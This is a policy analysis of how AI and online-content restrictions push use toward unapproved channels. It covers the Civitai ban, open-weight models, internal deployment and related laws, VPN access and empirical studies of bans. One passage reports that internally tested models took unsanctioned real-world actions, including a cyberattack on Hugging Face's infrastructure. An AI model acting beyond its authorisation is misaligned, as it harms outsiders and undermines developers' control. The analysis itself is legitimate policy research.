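Civitai is a website for sharing image models. Most of its files are adapters, small additions that make a larger model better at drawing a particular style, object or person. *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (Wagner and Cetinic, 2025) found 33,804 adapters designed to reproduce identifiable people, about 15% of the adapters on the site. Hawkins and colleagues found that 96% of a sample of 2,000 such models from Civitai and Hugging Face depicted women.

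In May 2025 Civitai banned models of real people, citing pressure from payment processors and new laws. 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* predicted that the ban would significantly hamper the making of nonconsensual pornography, "at least temporarily". But users had begun organising an archive earlier that month, when Civitai first said that its rules would have to change. The site also gave uploaders a short time before it removed their models.

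Civitai deleted at least 50,000 models. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reports that users re-uploaded over 5,000 of them to Hugging Face. Counted in models, the displacement ratio was roughly 0.1. The true ratio could be higher, because the reporter looked at only one site and users were still adding files.

A ratio based on use could be very different. The copies on Hugging Face had names such as "Test model", so nobody could find them by searching for a celebrity's name, and users had to look them up on a separate website first. Like the forms and the two-day wait at the Comedy Theatre, this extra step would hardly stop a determined person, but it probably put off many who were only curious.

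But the ban did not remove models from people's computers, so anyone who had already downloaded one did not need the new copy. Hawkins and colleagues counted almost 15 million downloads of about 35,000 such models, an average of more than 400 each.

Hugging Face banned sexual content made without consent but did not explicitly prohibit models of real people. It was also slow to act on complaints. Kamachee and colleagues report that some models stayed up for nearly five months despite several requests. The uploaders had moved to a site with a looser rule, much as Elizabethan players moved to Shoreditch to escape the City's aldermen.

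In both cases, a private company changed its own rules. Neither company needed an official's approval before release, so the cases show how users respond to a sudden restriction on something they already have. People might react less strongly to a rule that stopped a model from being released, because they would not have grown used to the model.

### Price, privacy and customisation

Restrictions seem to have little to do with why most businesses choose open-weight models. The House report says that companies adopt Chinese ones because they are cheap, easy to customise and nearly as good as the best American systems. *AI model costs are pushing startups towards cheaper open weights* (Constantin, 2026) gives the example of Harvey, a start-up whose gross margin fell from about 50% to minus 50% by June because of its spending on AI models. The margin became positive again after Harvey built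 a model on Kimi K3, an earlier version of Moonshot's leading model.

The companies that the House committees questioned were using Chinese models for ordinary work. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) lists customer assistance, coding and taking inventory among the uses at Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere. Airbnb runs its own versions of a Chinese model on American servers and uses them in about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. A hosted service would rarely refuse such requests. The committees began their inquiry in April, before the American order of June, so a wish to avoid that review cannot explain the use they were already investigating.

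This evidence is limited because companies are unlikely to tell a congressional committee that they use Chinese models to get round American safeguards. It also covers only three large businesses, so we can infer little from it about what individuals do at home.

Mozilla's survey of developers, which covers more people, found that 50% used both open and closed models, 29% used only open ones and 21% only closed ones. So nearly two-thirds of those who used open models also used closed ones. This fits an explanation based on price and convenience, but a developer could also use a hosted model for most work and an open one for whatever the hosted model refuses.

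Open models also made up eight of the top ten models by volume of text in August 2026 on OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to many models. On 3 August DeepSeek, a Chinese open-weight developer, overtook Google in weekly requests, after Google had led for 51 weeks. Anthropic had been forced to switch off its two models about seven weeks earlier, so some customers may have wanted a model that no government could suddenly make unavailable. But OpenRouter also makes it easy to switch to a cheaper model, and its figures do not show why people switched.

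Businesses that adopt open models to save money would still find it easier to avoid a later restriction. They already have staff who know how to run one, and may have the hardware. DoorDash told the committees that replacing one Chinese model would take six months, but it could switch away from most of its other uses almost immediately. Such a company could probably move its work to an open model fairly quickly if an approval rule removed a hosted model it used.

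### Protection from censorship, and misuse

Some people value open models because officials cannot control them. In *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom*, Gladstein (2026) draws on his work training activists with the Human Rights Foundation. He imagines a dissident who needs help to plan a protest overnight. If she asks a hosted chatbot, the company can read her questions, and her government may be able to demand them. The company may also require a credit card from a bank it trusts, which many people under authoritarian governments do not have. A model on her own laptop avoids both problems.

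Gladstein overstates his case when he says that no one can stop a person from downloading a model from a website like Hugging Face. By his own account, Nvidia has acquired Hugging Face, so an American authority could order Nvidia to remove a file, and a foreign government could block the site. He also admits that models small enough for a phone are too weak to run the AI assistants that activists need. A dissident is therefore best protected if she has a powerful computer and downloaded the model before anyone tried to stop her.

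A downloaded model may also be censored. China requires public chatbots to refuse certain political questions, although the Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models* describes the Chinese government as tolerating and encouraging open weights. A developer may train the same refusals into a downloadable model. The dissident might then need an altered version, so someone who wants one may not mean to do harm.

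The people depicted in Civitai's deleted models have a strong objection to Gladstein's argument. The privacy that protects an activist also protects a man who makes sexual images of a colleague, and the colleague has no provider to complain to. 10a Labs classified 411 of the 1,643 applications it examined, or 25%, as explicitly malicious. The rest could have either legitimate or harmful uses. The House report cites public reports that the attacker who breached several large South Korean financial institutions in the autumn of 2026 used an open-source hacking tool running on a Chinese model.

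Hosted services can also fail badly. Kamachee and colleagues describe one whose users were making up to 7,751 sexualised images an hour around the end of 2025. But the provider of a hosted service can change it for everyone, while the developer of an open-weight model has to build in any lasting protection before release.

Kamachee and colleagues think such protection can work even if imperfect. Their best evidence comes from three generations of one company's image model. The company removed sexual images from the training data for the second generation, but apparently not for the first or third. On Civitai they found 186 explicit variants of the second generation, compared with 37,075 of the first and 19,015 of the third.

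The filtering made the second generation less useful for this purpose, but users could keep the first, much as the King's Men revived plays that an earlier Master had approved. Herbert could ask to see those plays again, but an authority that started approving open-weight models in 2027 could not recall the copies people had downloaded in 2026.

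## Private, internal and foreign use of AI

A developer can avoid a rule about releases without publishing a model's parameters if it keeps the model for its own staff or offers it only to a few chosen organisations. If a government or developer keeps a hosted model out of one country, people there may still be able to reach it on computers in another.

### Models that stay inside the company

Developers normally use a new model themselves before they sell it. As Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues note in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026), OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for about six months before its launch. Anthropic's staff had an early version of Claude Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced it.

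Some models never go on sale. In August, Anthropic disclosed one called "Model 2". According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), the company used it "heavily" for coding, longer autonomous tasks and generating data. Anthropic said it had no plans to release Model 2 and that it often trains exploratory versions only for its own use.

The internal version of a model may have fewer safeguards and more powers than the public one. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, describe "helpful-only" models, which comply with any request, and internal systems that can change a company's code or start training runs.

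Developers may soon keep more of their best models to themselves. On 24 November, Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that many employees no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest models. Mills, who drew on more than two dozen unnamed sources, also reported that staff were debating whether to reserve future frontier models for internal use and whether to train new ones at all.

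OpenAI responded that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," and added that it might slow down or hold back even to its own disadvantage. It had already delayed part of a recent model's training to improve security.

The employees were worried about the models, not about an official refusing to approve them, so this is not displacement. Anthropic also kept Mythos Preview off general sale in April, two months before the American order on early government access. Delaney and colleagues suggest that a developer may also keep a model that speeds up AI research internal so that competitors can't use it. But if the rule applied only to releases, a slow approval process would give developers another reason to keep a model internal.

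A developer has far fewer employees than customers, so the displacement ratio measured in users would be close to 0. The ratio measured in computing could be much higher, because the developer could run more copies of the model for itself on the chips it would have needed to serve customers.

The public may also get the results of a model it cannot use. An Anthropic mathematician proved the Riemann hypothesis with an unreleased version of Claude, and anyone can read the proof. Mills mentions a proposal for companies to keep their best models to themselves and sell products based on them in science, mathematics and business. A rule about offering a model to the public would not necessarily cover a computer program or a drug that the model helped design.

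### Which laws reach internal use

Three American states have passed laws on the largest models, and all three laws deal separately with release and internal use. The table compares these laws with the European and Chinese rules.

| Law | Before release | Internal use | Can an official refuse internal use in advance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, 2025 | Publish a safety report | Published risk policy; confidential summaries about every three months | No |
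| New York, from 2027 | Publish a safety report | Much the same as California | No |
| Illinois, from 2027 | Publish a safety report | Confidential summaries; published policy and yearly outside audit from 2028 | No |
| EU AI Act | Test the largest models and document the risks | Disputed | No |
| China's Interim Measures | Security assessment and filing for most public chatbots | Exempt | No |

*California SB 53* (California Legislature, 2025) defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party. A developer must publish a transparency report by the time it deploys a model, but its own staff can use the model before then. A developer with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a policy that covers catastrophic risks from internal use, and send the state's emergency office summaries of any assessments of those risks, usually every three months. At that interval, a model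 like Mythos Preview could be used internally for six weeks and then become public, all between two summaries.

New York originally chose a stricter rule. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) defined "deploy" to include a developer's own use of a model. It barred developers from deploying a model if that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. But the definition of "deploy" did not cover using a model to train or evaluate models, so a developer might have argued that much of its AI research was exempt.

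That version never took effect. Governor Kathy Hochul approved it on 19 December 2025 on condition that the legislature bring it closer to California's law, according to the law firm Davis Polk. MLex's *New York expands requirements of state's AI transparency law* (2026) reports that she had signed the amendments by late March. New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) limits "deploy" to making a model available to third parties, as in California, and drops the ban on deploying a model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

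Illinois went further than either state by requiring independent audits. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* explains that auditors will check whether a developer has followed the law's requirements for its risk policy, which must cover internal use. The developer writes that policy, so an auditor could find that it had followed a weak one. Repeated violations can bring fines of up to $3 million, which is less than 0.6% of the revenue of any company large enough to need an audit. The text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* from before the bill's final passage let developers restrict auditors' copying and note-taking to protect secrets.

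Large developers in New York and Illinois must also register with the state, even if only their own staff use their models. Kwon and Casper point out that New York's register will identify the developers but not the models they run internally. Illinois' disclosure statement likewise covers the developers' owners, addresses and contacts.

The European Union's AI Act is unclear about general-purpose models that a company uses only internally. The Act covers AI systems that a company puts into service for its own use, but it refers to general-purpose models being placed "on the market". Apollo Research's *All Governances Papers* describes how a developer could use this difference in wording to argue that the Act does not cover an internal model.

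*Recital 97*, part of the EU AI Act's explanatory text, exempts a model that its developer uses only for internal processes, if those processes are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. But it adds that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) reads the exemption the same way.

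The Act's exemption for research before a model goes on the market adds to the doubt, and Pistillo (2025), in *Internal deployment in the AI Act*, calls it an open question whether the Act covers internal deployment. Kwon and Casper think the Act would cover most internal models in regular use, because developers build them into larger systems. Their reading is more convincing for a model that writes a company's commercial software every day than for one that a few researchers are testing. Even if the Act applies, the regulator would mostly receive a general description of the company's safety procedures, since the detailed report on a model is due only when the model goes on the market.

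### What it would take to control internal use

A legislature would have to require approval before a developer used a model internally to close this route. It could base most of that rule on New York's first definition of "deploy", and the SAFE AI Act would also apply at that stage. If a law forbids only unapproved releases, withholding approval does not affect a company that does not want to release its model. Kwon and Casper find this weakness in a 2025 federal bill, under which the government could order developers to hand over code and parameters but could not enforce the order against a developer that kept its model internal.

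Officials would also have to know that the model existed. The public can see when a company launches a chatbot, but not when its engineers start relying on a new model. Kwon and Casper contrast this with nuclear power, where government inspectors work at the plants. Someone inspecting AI would have to keep track of a model that may change every day as its developer trains it further and connects it to new tools.

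Delay would be one of the main drawbacks. A 30-day review would have taken up 30 of the 42 days that Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview before its announcement. Safety researchers would also have to wait unless the law exempted them, but a developer would use a research exemption to avoid the rule, as the Royal Court had used its free dress rehearsal.

Inspection creates security risks too, since each inspector is another person who could leak a model's parameters. Delaney and colleagues recommend that developers report their precautions against disloyal employees only in confidence, because publishing the details could help those employees evade them.

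### Chosen partners, private firms and the theatre club

In April 2026 Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to a small group of cybersecurity partners. Delaney and colleagues report that Anthropic did not plan a general commercial release, because attackers could have used the model to find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers. OpenAI's restriction in September was narrower. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that OpenAI planned to release its Astra model broadly but at first limit the strongest hacking abilities to trusted testers.

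A firm can also run an AI model for its own staff, on its own computers or rented ones. Like a theatre club, both arrangements exclude the general public, but they differ from a club in other ways.

| | Theatre club | Release to partners | Private use in a firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who gets in | Almost anyone who applies | Organisations the developer chooses, sometimes with officials | Staff, and sometimes customers through the firm's products |
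| Fee or contract | Five shillings, a form and a 48-hour wait | An agreement with the developer | A contract with a provider, or the terms of a downloaded model |
| Who can inspect | Any member, including critics and police | The developer, the partners and any officials they admit | The firm, and to some extent its provider |

The Comedy Theatre's club grew so large because anyone could pay to join. A small business can't pay to join a partner programme if the developer doesn't want it there. Restricted release therefore replaces much less of the lost public use than the Comedy did, and is more like the Sunday societies, which had small audiences.

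Clubs were also much easier to inspect than a company's internal use of AI. Outsiders could apply for membership, the police could watch *Saved* and *A Patriot for Me* from the stalls, and newspapers could review them. People outside the company have no similar way to find out what Model 2 does.

Under the order of June 2026, American officials can help choose the partners, whereas the Lord Chamberlain tolerated the clubs but did not help pick their members. WilmerHale describes a related "clearinghouse", led by the Treasury, in which agencies and AI companies can deal with security weaknesses together.

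The comparison with clubs fails most clearly over harm to outsiders. Showing *Cat on a Hot Tin Roof* to members at the Comedy harmed nobody else. But Fortune reports that models Anthropic and OpenAI were testing internally took unsanctioned actions in the real world, including a cyberattack on Hugging Face's infrastructure. Officials could reasonably leave clubs alone because members had filled in a form and chosen to be there. That argument does not apply to an AI model with internet access, which can harm outsiders who, like Hugging Face, have not agreed to the risk.

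Even the duty to report incidents may not cover such an attack. In California, a developer that loses control of a model must report it only if someone dies or is injured. An attack that harmed only computers might still have to be reported if it did more than $1 billion of damage, or if the model had deceived its developer in a way that materially increased the risk of catastrophe. The first version of New York's law was broader and covered a model acting without a user's request, if the incident gave evidence of an increased risk of critical harm.

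The state laws cover some restricted releases. In California, giving a partner a frontier model to use counts as deployment because the partner is a third party, so the developer must publish a transparency report. The law makes an exception for access mainly to develop or evaluate the model. A bank that uses a model to find flaws in its own software is not evaluating the model, but the model's developer might describe the arrangement that way, much as theatre managers called their plays burlettas. A regulator could limit the exception to named testers who report only on the model. However, if approval took weeks, the bank would have to wait that long before it could use the model to find flaws in its software and repair them.

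Private use within firms is harder to regulate. New York's law doesn't cover companies that only use, license or host other developers' models, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). China also exempts private use. The EU AI Act is broader because it covers putting an AI system into service for one's own use, so it applies to an employer that builds software to rank its job applicants, even if the employer only uses it in-house.

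To close this route completely, a regulator would have to license every firm that uses a model, instead of a few developers. The European approach of regulating particular uses, such as hiring, would cost much less, but it would miss an employee who used the firm's model for something else.

### Foreign services

OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their chatbots in mainland China, and the Chinese government blocks ChatGPT. Users there can get past the block with a virtual private network (VPN), software that sends their internet traffic through a computer in another country. They may still need a foreign phone number to open an account and a foreign bank card to pay. Some buy access from resellers who have accounts.

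These users are hard to count because someone in Shanghai whose VPN runs through Tokyo appears to be in Japan. Honglin Bao, Mengyi Sun and Misha Teplitskiy looked for indirect evidence in scientific preprints, papers that researchers post before a journal has accepted them. They trained a classifier to recognise words that early versions of ChatGPT overused, such as "delve". They estimated that by August 2023 researchers had used ChatGPT in about 12.6% of preprints, and that the share was higher in countries where OpenAI did not offer the chatbot, including China and Russia.

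The researchers also compared Asian countries where English is not an official language, and again found more use where ChatGPT was unavailable. This makes it less likely that the difference arose only because scientists in those countries needed more help with English. The findings are good evidence that many Chinese scientists got round the restrictions, although a co-author abroad may have edited some of the papers. They are weaker evidence about other people, who have fewer foreign colleagues and less reason to write in English.

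Companies have got round the restrictions on a large scale. In February 2026 Anthropic said that three Chinese developers had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. They used commercial proxy services, one of which ran over 20,000 accounts at once. Anthropic had a commercial interest in publicising this, and could count only the accounts it had detected. The developers wanted Claude's answers to train their own models, so the figures do not show how much ordinary Chinese businesses use Claude.

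Providers can check where a connection comes from, ask for a phone number and look for groups of accounts that behave alike. OpenAI began blocking software connections from unsupported countries in July 2024. At that time, eligible Chinese businesses could still use its models through Microsoft, which ran them in data centres outside mainland China. In September 2025 Anthropic also barred companies with majority owners in unsupported countries, wherever the companies were based.

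Governments can act through other companies as well as by blocking websites. Apple removed many chatbot apps from its Chinese store in August 2023, shortly before China's Interim Measures took effect. A government can also press the provider to block users, as Italy did with ChatGPT that year.

A law can apply to a foreign provider without giving officials much power over it. Pistillo discusses a clause that applies the EU AI Act when people in the Union use an AI system's output, even if the provider is elsewhere. New York's law applies to developers that make their models available in the state. Both the EU and New York would find it difficult to collect a fine from a company with no office or property in their territory, and might have to block the service instead.

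A government could close this route only by blocking VPNs or making AI companies verify each user's identity and location. Businesses use VPNs to protect their data, so a general ban would affect many people with no interest in an unapproved chatbot. Identity checks would endanger dissidents who cannot safely give their names to an AI company. The checks would also need to be in place before a restriction began. Anthropic presumably lacked them in June 2026, when it shut off two models for everyone.

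China already had a national system for filtering the internet when ChatGPT appeared, so blocking one more service took little extra effort. A country without such a system would have to build one to block chatbots, and its officials could then use it to block newspapers too.

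## What studies of restrictions have measured

No study appears to have measured how much AI use moves to unapproved systems because an authority must approve models or their answers, even in China, which has had such a rule since August 2023. The available studies are about bans, website closures and age checks. One of the bans was on ChatGPT, and most of the other restrictions concerned pornography or hate speech.

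These restrictions usually take away more than an approval rule would. Italians lost all access to ChatGPT when a regulator banned it, whereas a business waiting for officials to approve a new model can usually keep using an older one. Most users should therefore be less likely to turn to unlicensed channels under an approval rule than under a ban. The exception is people who want the content that officials forbid, since no approved system will provide it.

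### Deepfake forums after a new law

On 28 April 2025 the US House of Representatives passed the Take It Down Act, which makes it a federal crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI. President Trump had already indicated he would sign it. Within a week MrDeepfakes, one of the largest websites for sexual fakes, closed. It said a "critical service provider" had permanently ended its service, but nobody has confirmed that the Act was the reason.

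In *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) studied what happened next on three other sites by counting weekly posts from November 2024 to September 2025. They call two of the sites Website A and Website B to avoid advertising them. The third is 4chan, an anonymous forum with a board where people ask others to find or make sexual images.

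Because the sites may have been growing anyway, the researchers used a synthetic control, which uses things an event should not have affected to estimate what would have happened without it. For Website A, these were its other pornographic sections. A computer program looked for a weighted mix of them, such as 60% of one and 40% of another, whose weekly number of posts had closely matched the deepfake section's before the vote. The same mix was then used to estimate the number for the weeks after the vote. The effect is the difference between that estimate and the real count.

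To test whether chance could explain the difference, they repeated the calculation for each of the other sections as if the law had targeted it. They then ranked all the sections by how far each departed from its own estimate after the vote, relative to how well the estimate had fitted before.

| Site and category | Weekly posts above or below the estimate | Rank |
|---|---|---|
| Website A, fakes and deepfakes | +737 | 1st of 27 |
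| Website B, "AI-generated" | +103 | 1st of 51 |
| Website B, "Fakes" | +17 | 23rd of 43 |
| Website B, "Celebrities" | −65 | 8th of 48 |
| 4chan, adult requests | +3,294 | 1st of 10 |

The changes in "Fakes" and "Celebrities" could easily be due to chance. The 4chan result is less certain than it looks, because a board would rank first out of ten by chance one time in ten. But the board is a reasonable measure of demand for fake sexual images, since 86% of a sample of 1,000 opening posts there asked for them. Website A also gained 111 more new contributors a week than estimated, counting as new only those who had posted nothing for two months.

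The vote and the closure of MrDeepfakes came so close together that the study cannot separate their effects. On Website A, posts had also started to rise above the estimate in mid-March, six weeks before the vote. The closure cannot explain this early rise, but some users may have been reacting to Britain's Online Safety Act, which had a deadline at about that time, or expecting the American law. An incident that took 4chan offline from 14 to 25 April also complicates the results for that site.

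The comparison sections also contained mostly ordinary pornography. If better image tools made fakes easier to produce that spring, posts in the deepfake sections would have risen faster than the estimates even without a law or closure. In May, Civitai banned models of real people, which may have added to the requests on 4chan.

We can't calculate the displacement ratio r because nobody knows how many posts MrDeepfakes would have had if it had stayed open. A rough calculation suggests that most of the increase did not come from MrDeepfakes. The site had 48,734 posts in about seven years, or about 130 a week. Website A alone gained 737 a week. If all of those had come from MrDeepfakes, and it was still getting posts at its average rate, r would be more than 5. MrDeepfakes may have been much busier than average by 2025, but probably not more than five times as busy.

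Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro conclude that the law and the closure mainly moved the posting of fakes from one site to another. Their figures better support a weaker conclusion, that the two together did not reduce posting on these three sites.

### Italy's ban on ChatGPT

Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT on 1 April 2023. It objected to how OpenAI had collected personal data to train the model, and lifted the ban four weeks later after OpenAI responded to its concerns. Because the ban was sudden and affected only one country, economists could compare Italian programmers with programmers elsewhere.

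Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, studied Italy's ChatGPT ban using records of more than 8,000 users in Italy, Austria and France from GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. Among users who listed an employer or other organisation, about 24 in 1,000 normally published a finished version of a program on a given day. In Italy that number fell by about half for the first two business days of the ban and then recovered. Searches for VPNs rose by 52 points on Google's 100-point scale on the first working day. The economists inferred that programmers had lost time finding a way round the ban and then gone back to work.

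The fall of a half is a weak result because it concerns a rare event. Broader measures in the same study, such as the total number of changes users made, showed no clear effect. The economists later replaced the paper with *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024), which uses data on over 36,000 users and adds Spain to the comparison. It found no systematic fall in output among experienced programmers. Less experienced ones were about 10% more likely to record some output in the first two business days after the ban, perhaps because they were no longer spending time on ChatGPT's mistakes. The economists now call their evidence about VPNs tentative. *Beyond Code* (2025), another study of the same ban, found an immediate 8.7% fall in programmers' productivity.

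None of these figures can be turned into a displacement ratio. A search for a VPN may lead to a month of use or to nothing, and people use VPNs for many other purposes. Output on GitHub is an even less direct measure. If it hardly changed, most programmers may have reached ChatGPT through a VPN, in which case r would be near 1. But they may also never have relied on ChatGPT much, or they may have complied with the ban by switching to GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant that remained legal in Italy.

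### ChatGPT where it was never available

The longer restriction in China gives a better idea of the ratio, because any use of ChatGPT there is unlicensed. *Where there's a will there's a way* (Bao, Sun and Teplitskiy, 2024), a study of vocabulary in scientific preprints, estimated that by August 2023 researchers had used ChatGPT in about 22% of preprints from China and 11% of those from countries with legal access.

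Suppose Chinese scientists would have used ChatGPT in x% of their preprints if it had been legal. The restriction removed all of that licensed use, so L = x and the ratio r = 22/x. If x is 22, r is 1. For r to be 0.5, x would have to be 44, four times the rate in countries with access. That seems very high for a product that was nine months old, even though Chinese scientists may well have wanted more help with English than others did. The ratio among scientists was therefore probably well above 0.5.

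This estimate depends on the classifier, which also flagged 2% to 5% of preprints from before ChatGPT existed. It covered only abstracts, so it would miss scientists who used ChatGPT for coding but not for writing. Help from colleagues abroad probably does not explain the overall difference between restricted and other countries, because the main comparison counted a paper as lacking access only if none of its authors had access. The ratio for people outside science could be far lower.

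### Age checks on pornography

Since January 2023 Louisiana has required websites with a large share of pornography to verify that visitors are adults. By January 2026, 25 states had active laws of this kind, according to *Adequately Tailoring Age Verification Regulations* (2026). Of the two largest sites, Pornhub checked ages in Louisiana and blocked visitors from nearly all the states that later passed such laws, while XVideos, which is based in the Czech Republic, ignored the laws.

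Lang, Listyg and colleagues (2025), in *Do Age-Verification Bills Change Search Behavior?*, compared Google searches in these states with synthetic controls made from states without such laws. They published their plan in advance, which limited their freedom to pick a favourable method afterwards. Over the three months after a law took effect, searches for Pornhub were 51% lower than estimated from the controls, while searches for XVideos were 48.1% higher and searches for VPNs 23.6% higher. They also tried 800 variations of the method for each search term. Searches for Pornhub fell and those for XVideos rose in about 98% of them, but searches for VPNs rose in only 81%. The published version, *Age Verification and Public Adaptation* (2026), reports the same main figures.

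It is tempting to divide 48.1 by 51 and conclude that r is 0.94. That would be wrong, because Pornhub had about three times as many searches as XVideos to begin with. If XVideos' searches before the law count as 1 and Pornhub's as 3:

L = 0.51 × 3 = 1.53

U = 0.481 × 1 = 0.481

r = 0.481 / 1.53 ≈ 0.31

XVideos therefore gained a little under a third of the searches that Pornhub lost. This ratio assumes that searches are a fair measure of visits and that nobody moved to other sites. Neither assumption is quite true, and the ratio changes considerably without them. The two sites together had only about 40% of the market, so other unchecked sites probably gained visitors too. Companies that complied with the laws reported losing 80% or more of their traffic, a much larger fall than in searches.

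| Assumption | L | U | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searches for the two sites only | 1.53 | 0.48 | 0.31 |
| Other unchecked sites, together as large as XVideos, grew equally fast | 1.53 | 0.96 | 0.63 |
| Pornhub lost 80% of its visits, and XVideos gained 48.1% | 2.40 | 0.48 | 0.20 |

In all three ratios, people who used a VPN to reach Pornhub without an age check appear in L but not in U, because Google would count their searches in another state. Including them in U would raise r.

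The ratios also combine adults with children, whom the laws were meant to protect, because Google's data do not show users' ages. Some evidence about children comes from Britain, where pornographic sites have had to check ages since 25 July 2025. AVN's *Ofcom Releases Annual Report on AV Usage, TikTok Probed* (2026) quotes findings by Ofcom, the communications regulator, that about 8% of children who used the internet tried to reach pornography, and that half of those reached only sites with age checks. Nearly nine in ten visits lasted under 30 seconds, which suggests that most ended at the check.

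The other half of these children reached at least one site without a check. Some would have gone there anyway, so not all of them are evidence of displacement. PocketGamer.biz's *Ofcom warns children remain exposed to online safety risks across platforms* reports a survey in which 5% of children said they had got round an age check and 16% thought they could. Children may not admit getting round a check to a researcher. Ofcom also has an interest in showing that its rules work, although its *Report on the use of age assurance* presents the results as early findings.

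British use of VPNs shows how much a ratio can depend on when researchers measure it. Jain reports in *UK Age Verification Witnesses Boost in VPN Usage* that about 650,000 people a day used a VPN before the age verification rule. The number reached 1.5 million by mid-August but fell to around 900,000 by November, so about 70% of the increase had gone within three months. Some users may have lost interest or decided to prove their age, while others may have found a site that did not ask.

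### Reddit's bans of 2015

In 2015 Reddit, a website made up of many discussion forums, banned several of them for harassment. They included r/CoonTown, a racist forum, and r/fatpeoplehate, a forum for ridiculing photographs of overweight people. The latter had over 150,000 subscribers, according to *Online conspiracy communities are more resilient to deplatforming* (Monti, Cinelli and colleagues, 2023).

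Eshwar Chandrasekharan and colleagues published the best-known study of these two bans in 2017. They compiled lists of hateful words typical of each forum and measured how often its members used them elsewhere on Reddit, compared with similar users of other forums. More members than expected stopped using their accounts. Those who stayed used at least 80% less hate speech, and the forums they moved to did not become noticeably more hateful. *The Aftermath of Disbanding an Online Hateful Community* (2018) likewise found that members of r/fatpeoplehate commented less after the ban and were more likely to stop commenting altogether.

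Within Reddit, the ban stopped most of the hate speech. The study did not measure what people wrote after they left, and some went to Voat, a similar site with looser rules. Suppose members had written 100 hateful comments a day, half of them by people who then left. If those who stayed cut theirs from 50 to 10, Reddit would lose 90 in total. If everyone who left wrote just as much on Voat, r would be 50/90, or 0.56. If only a fifth of them did, r would be 10/90, or 0.11. In both cases, hateful comments by those who stayed would fall by the same 80%.

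### What predicts movement

These cases differ in too many ways to tell how much each difference contributed to displacement, but they suggest some conditions that make it more likely.

Bans are less likely to stop people who are strongly attached to what is banned. Monti and colleagues compared r/fatpeoplehate with GreatAwakening, a forum for QAnon conspiracy theory followers that Reddit banned in 2018. Some users from each group moved to Voat, where the QAnon followers were more likely to stay active and find their old contacts. Strength of belief may not fully explain the difference, because Voat had serious technical trouble in 2015, when r/fatpeoplehate users were moving there.

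Reddit's milder measure, the quarantine, also affected committed users less than newcomers. A quarantine removes a forum from Reddit's search results and shows visitors a warning before they enter. *Reddit Community Interventions and Cross-Platform Response* (2026) reports that quarantines greatly reduced the number of people joining, while existing members changed their behaviour little. It also describes two other banned groups that set up their own websites, where fewer people took part but some of what they wrote became more extreme. For groups like these, a ratio based on users could understate how much of the harm moved with them.

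The effort of switching also matters, and even a small obstacle can deter many people. In Louisiana, Pornhub stayed open to adults, who could prove their age through a service that told the site only that they were over 18. Yet searches for Pornhub fell there by about 35 points on Google's scale, almost the same as the average of 34 across all the states studied. Pornhub had blocked access completely in most of those states. Visits must have fallen further where it was blocked, but the age check alone evidently turned many people away, since it was easier to type the address of another free site.

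That site was also very similar to the one they were leaving. Voat was a poorer substitute for Reddit. Horta Ribeiro, Jhaver and colleagues (2020) note in *Do Platform Migrations Compromise Content Moderation?* that alternatives to Reddit struggled to offer the same variety of forums. Someone who left Reddit over one forum also gave up the convenience of having all the others in the same place. A close legal substitute, however, reduces displacement. Italian programmers could use Copilot without breaking any rule, and the more of them it satisfied, the fewer needed a VPN. Displacement under AI approval would therefore depend partly on how far the approved models fall short of the refused one, and how far the unapproved models do.

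Displacement also depends on whether anyone acts against the new channel. Members of r/fatpeoplehate created replacement forums on Reddit, but Reddit quickly banned those too, according to *Behavior Change in Response to Subreddit Bans and External Events* (2021). *I Can't Keep It Up* (2022) records that Voat's web host cancelled the site's contract on 19 June 2015, just as many of those members were joining. In September 2026, Ofcom fined a pornography company £700,000 for having no age checks and another £30,000 for not answering a request for information (Ofcom, 2026). The company's site introduced the checks.

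The deepfake sites faced much less pressure. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro saw no sign that any of the three was removing fakes during their study. The Take It Down Act gave websites until May 2026 to set up a process for removing images on request, so that requirement was not yet in force. Website A ignores such requests, and its registration and hosting records point to Belize. Enforcing the law against it there would be hard, just as it is hard for an American state to collect a fine from XVideos in the Czech Republic.

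Officials can still make a foreign site harder to find. Ofcom's chief executive has asked search engines to stop leading children so easily to pornography sites that lack age checks. This would do little to stop people who already know a site's address.
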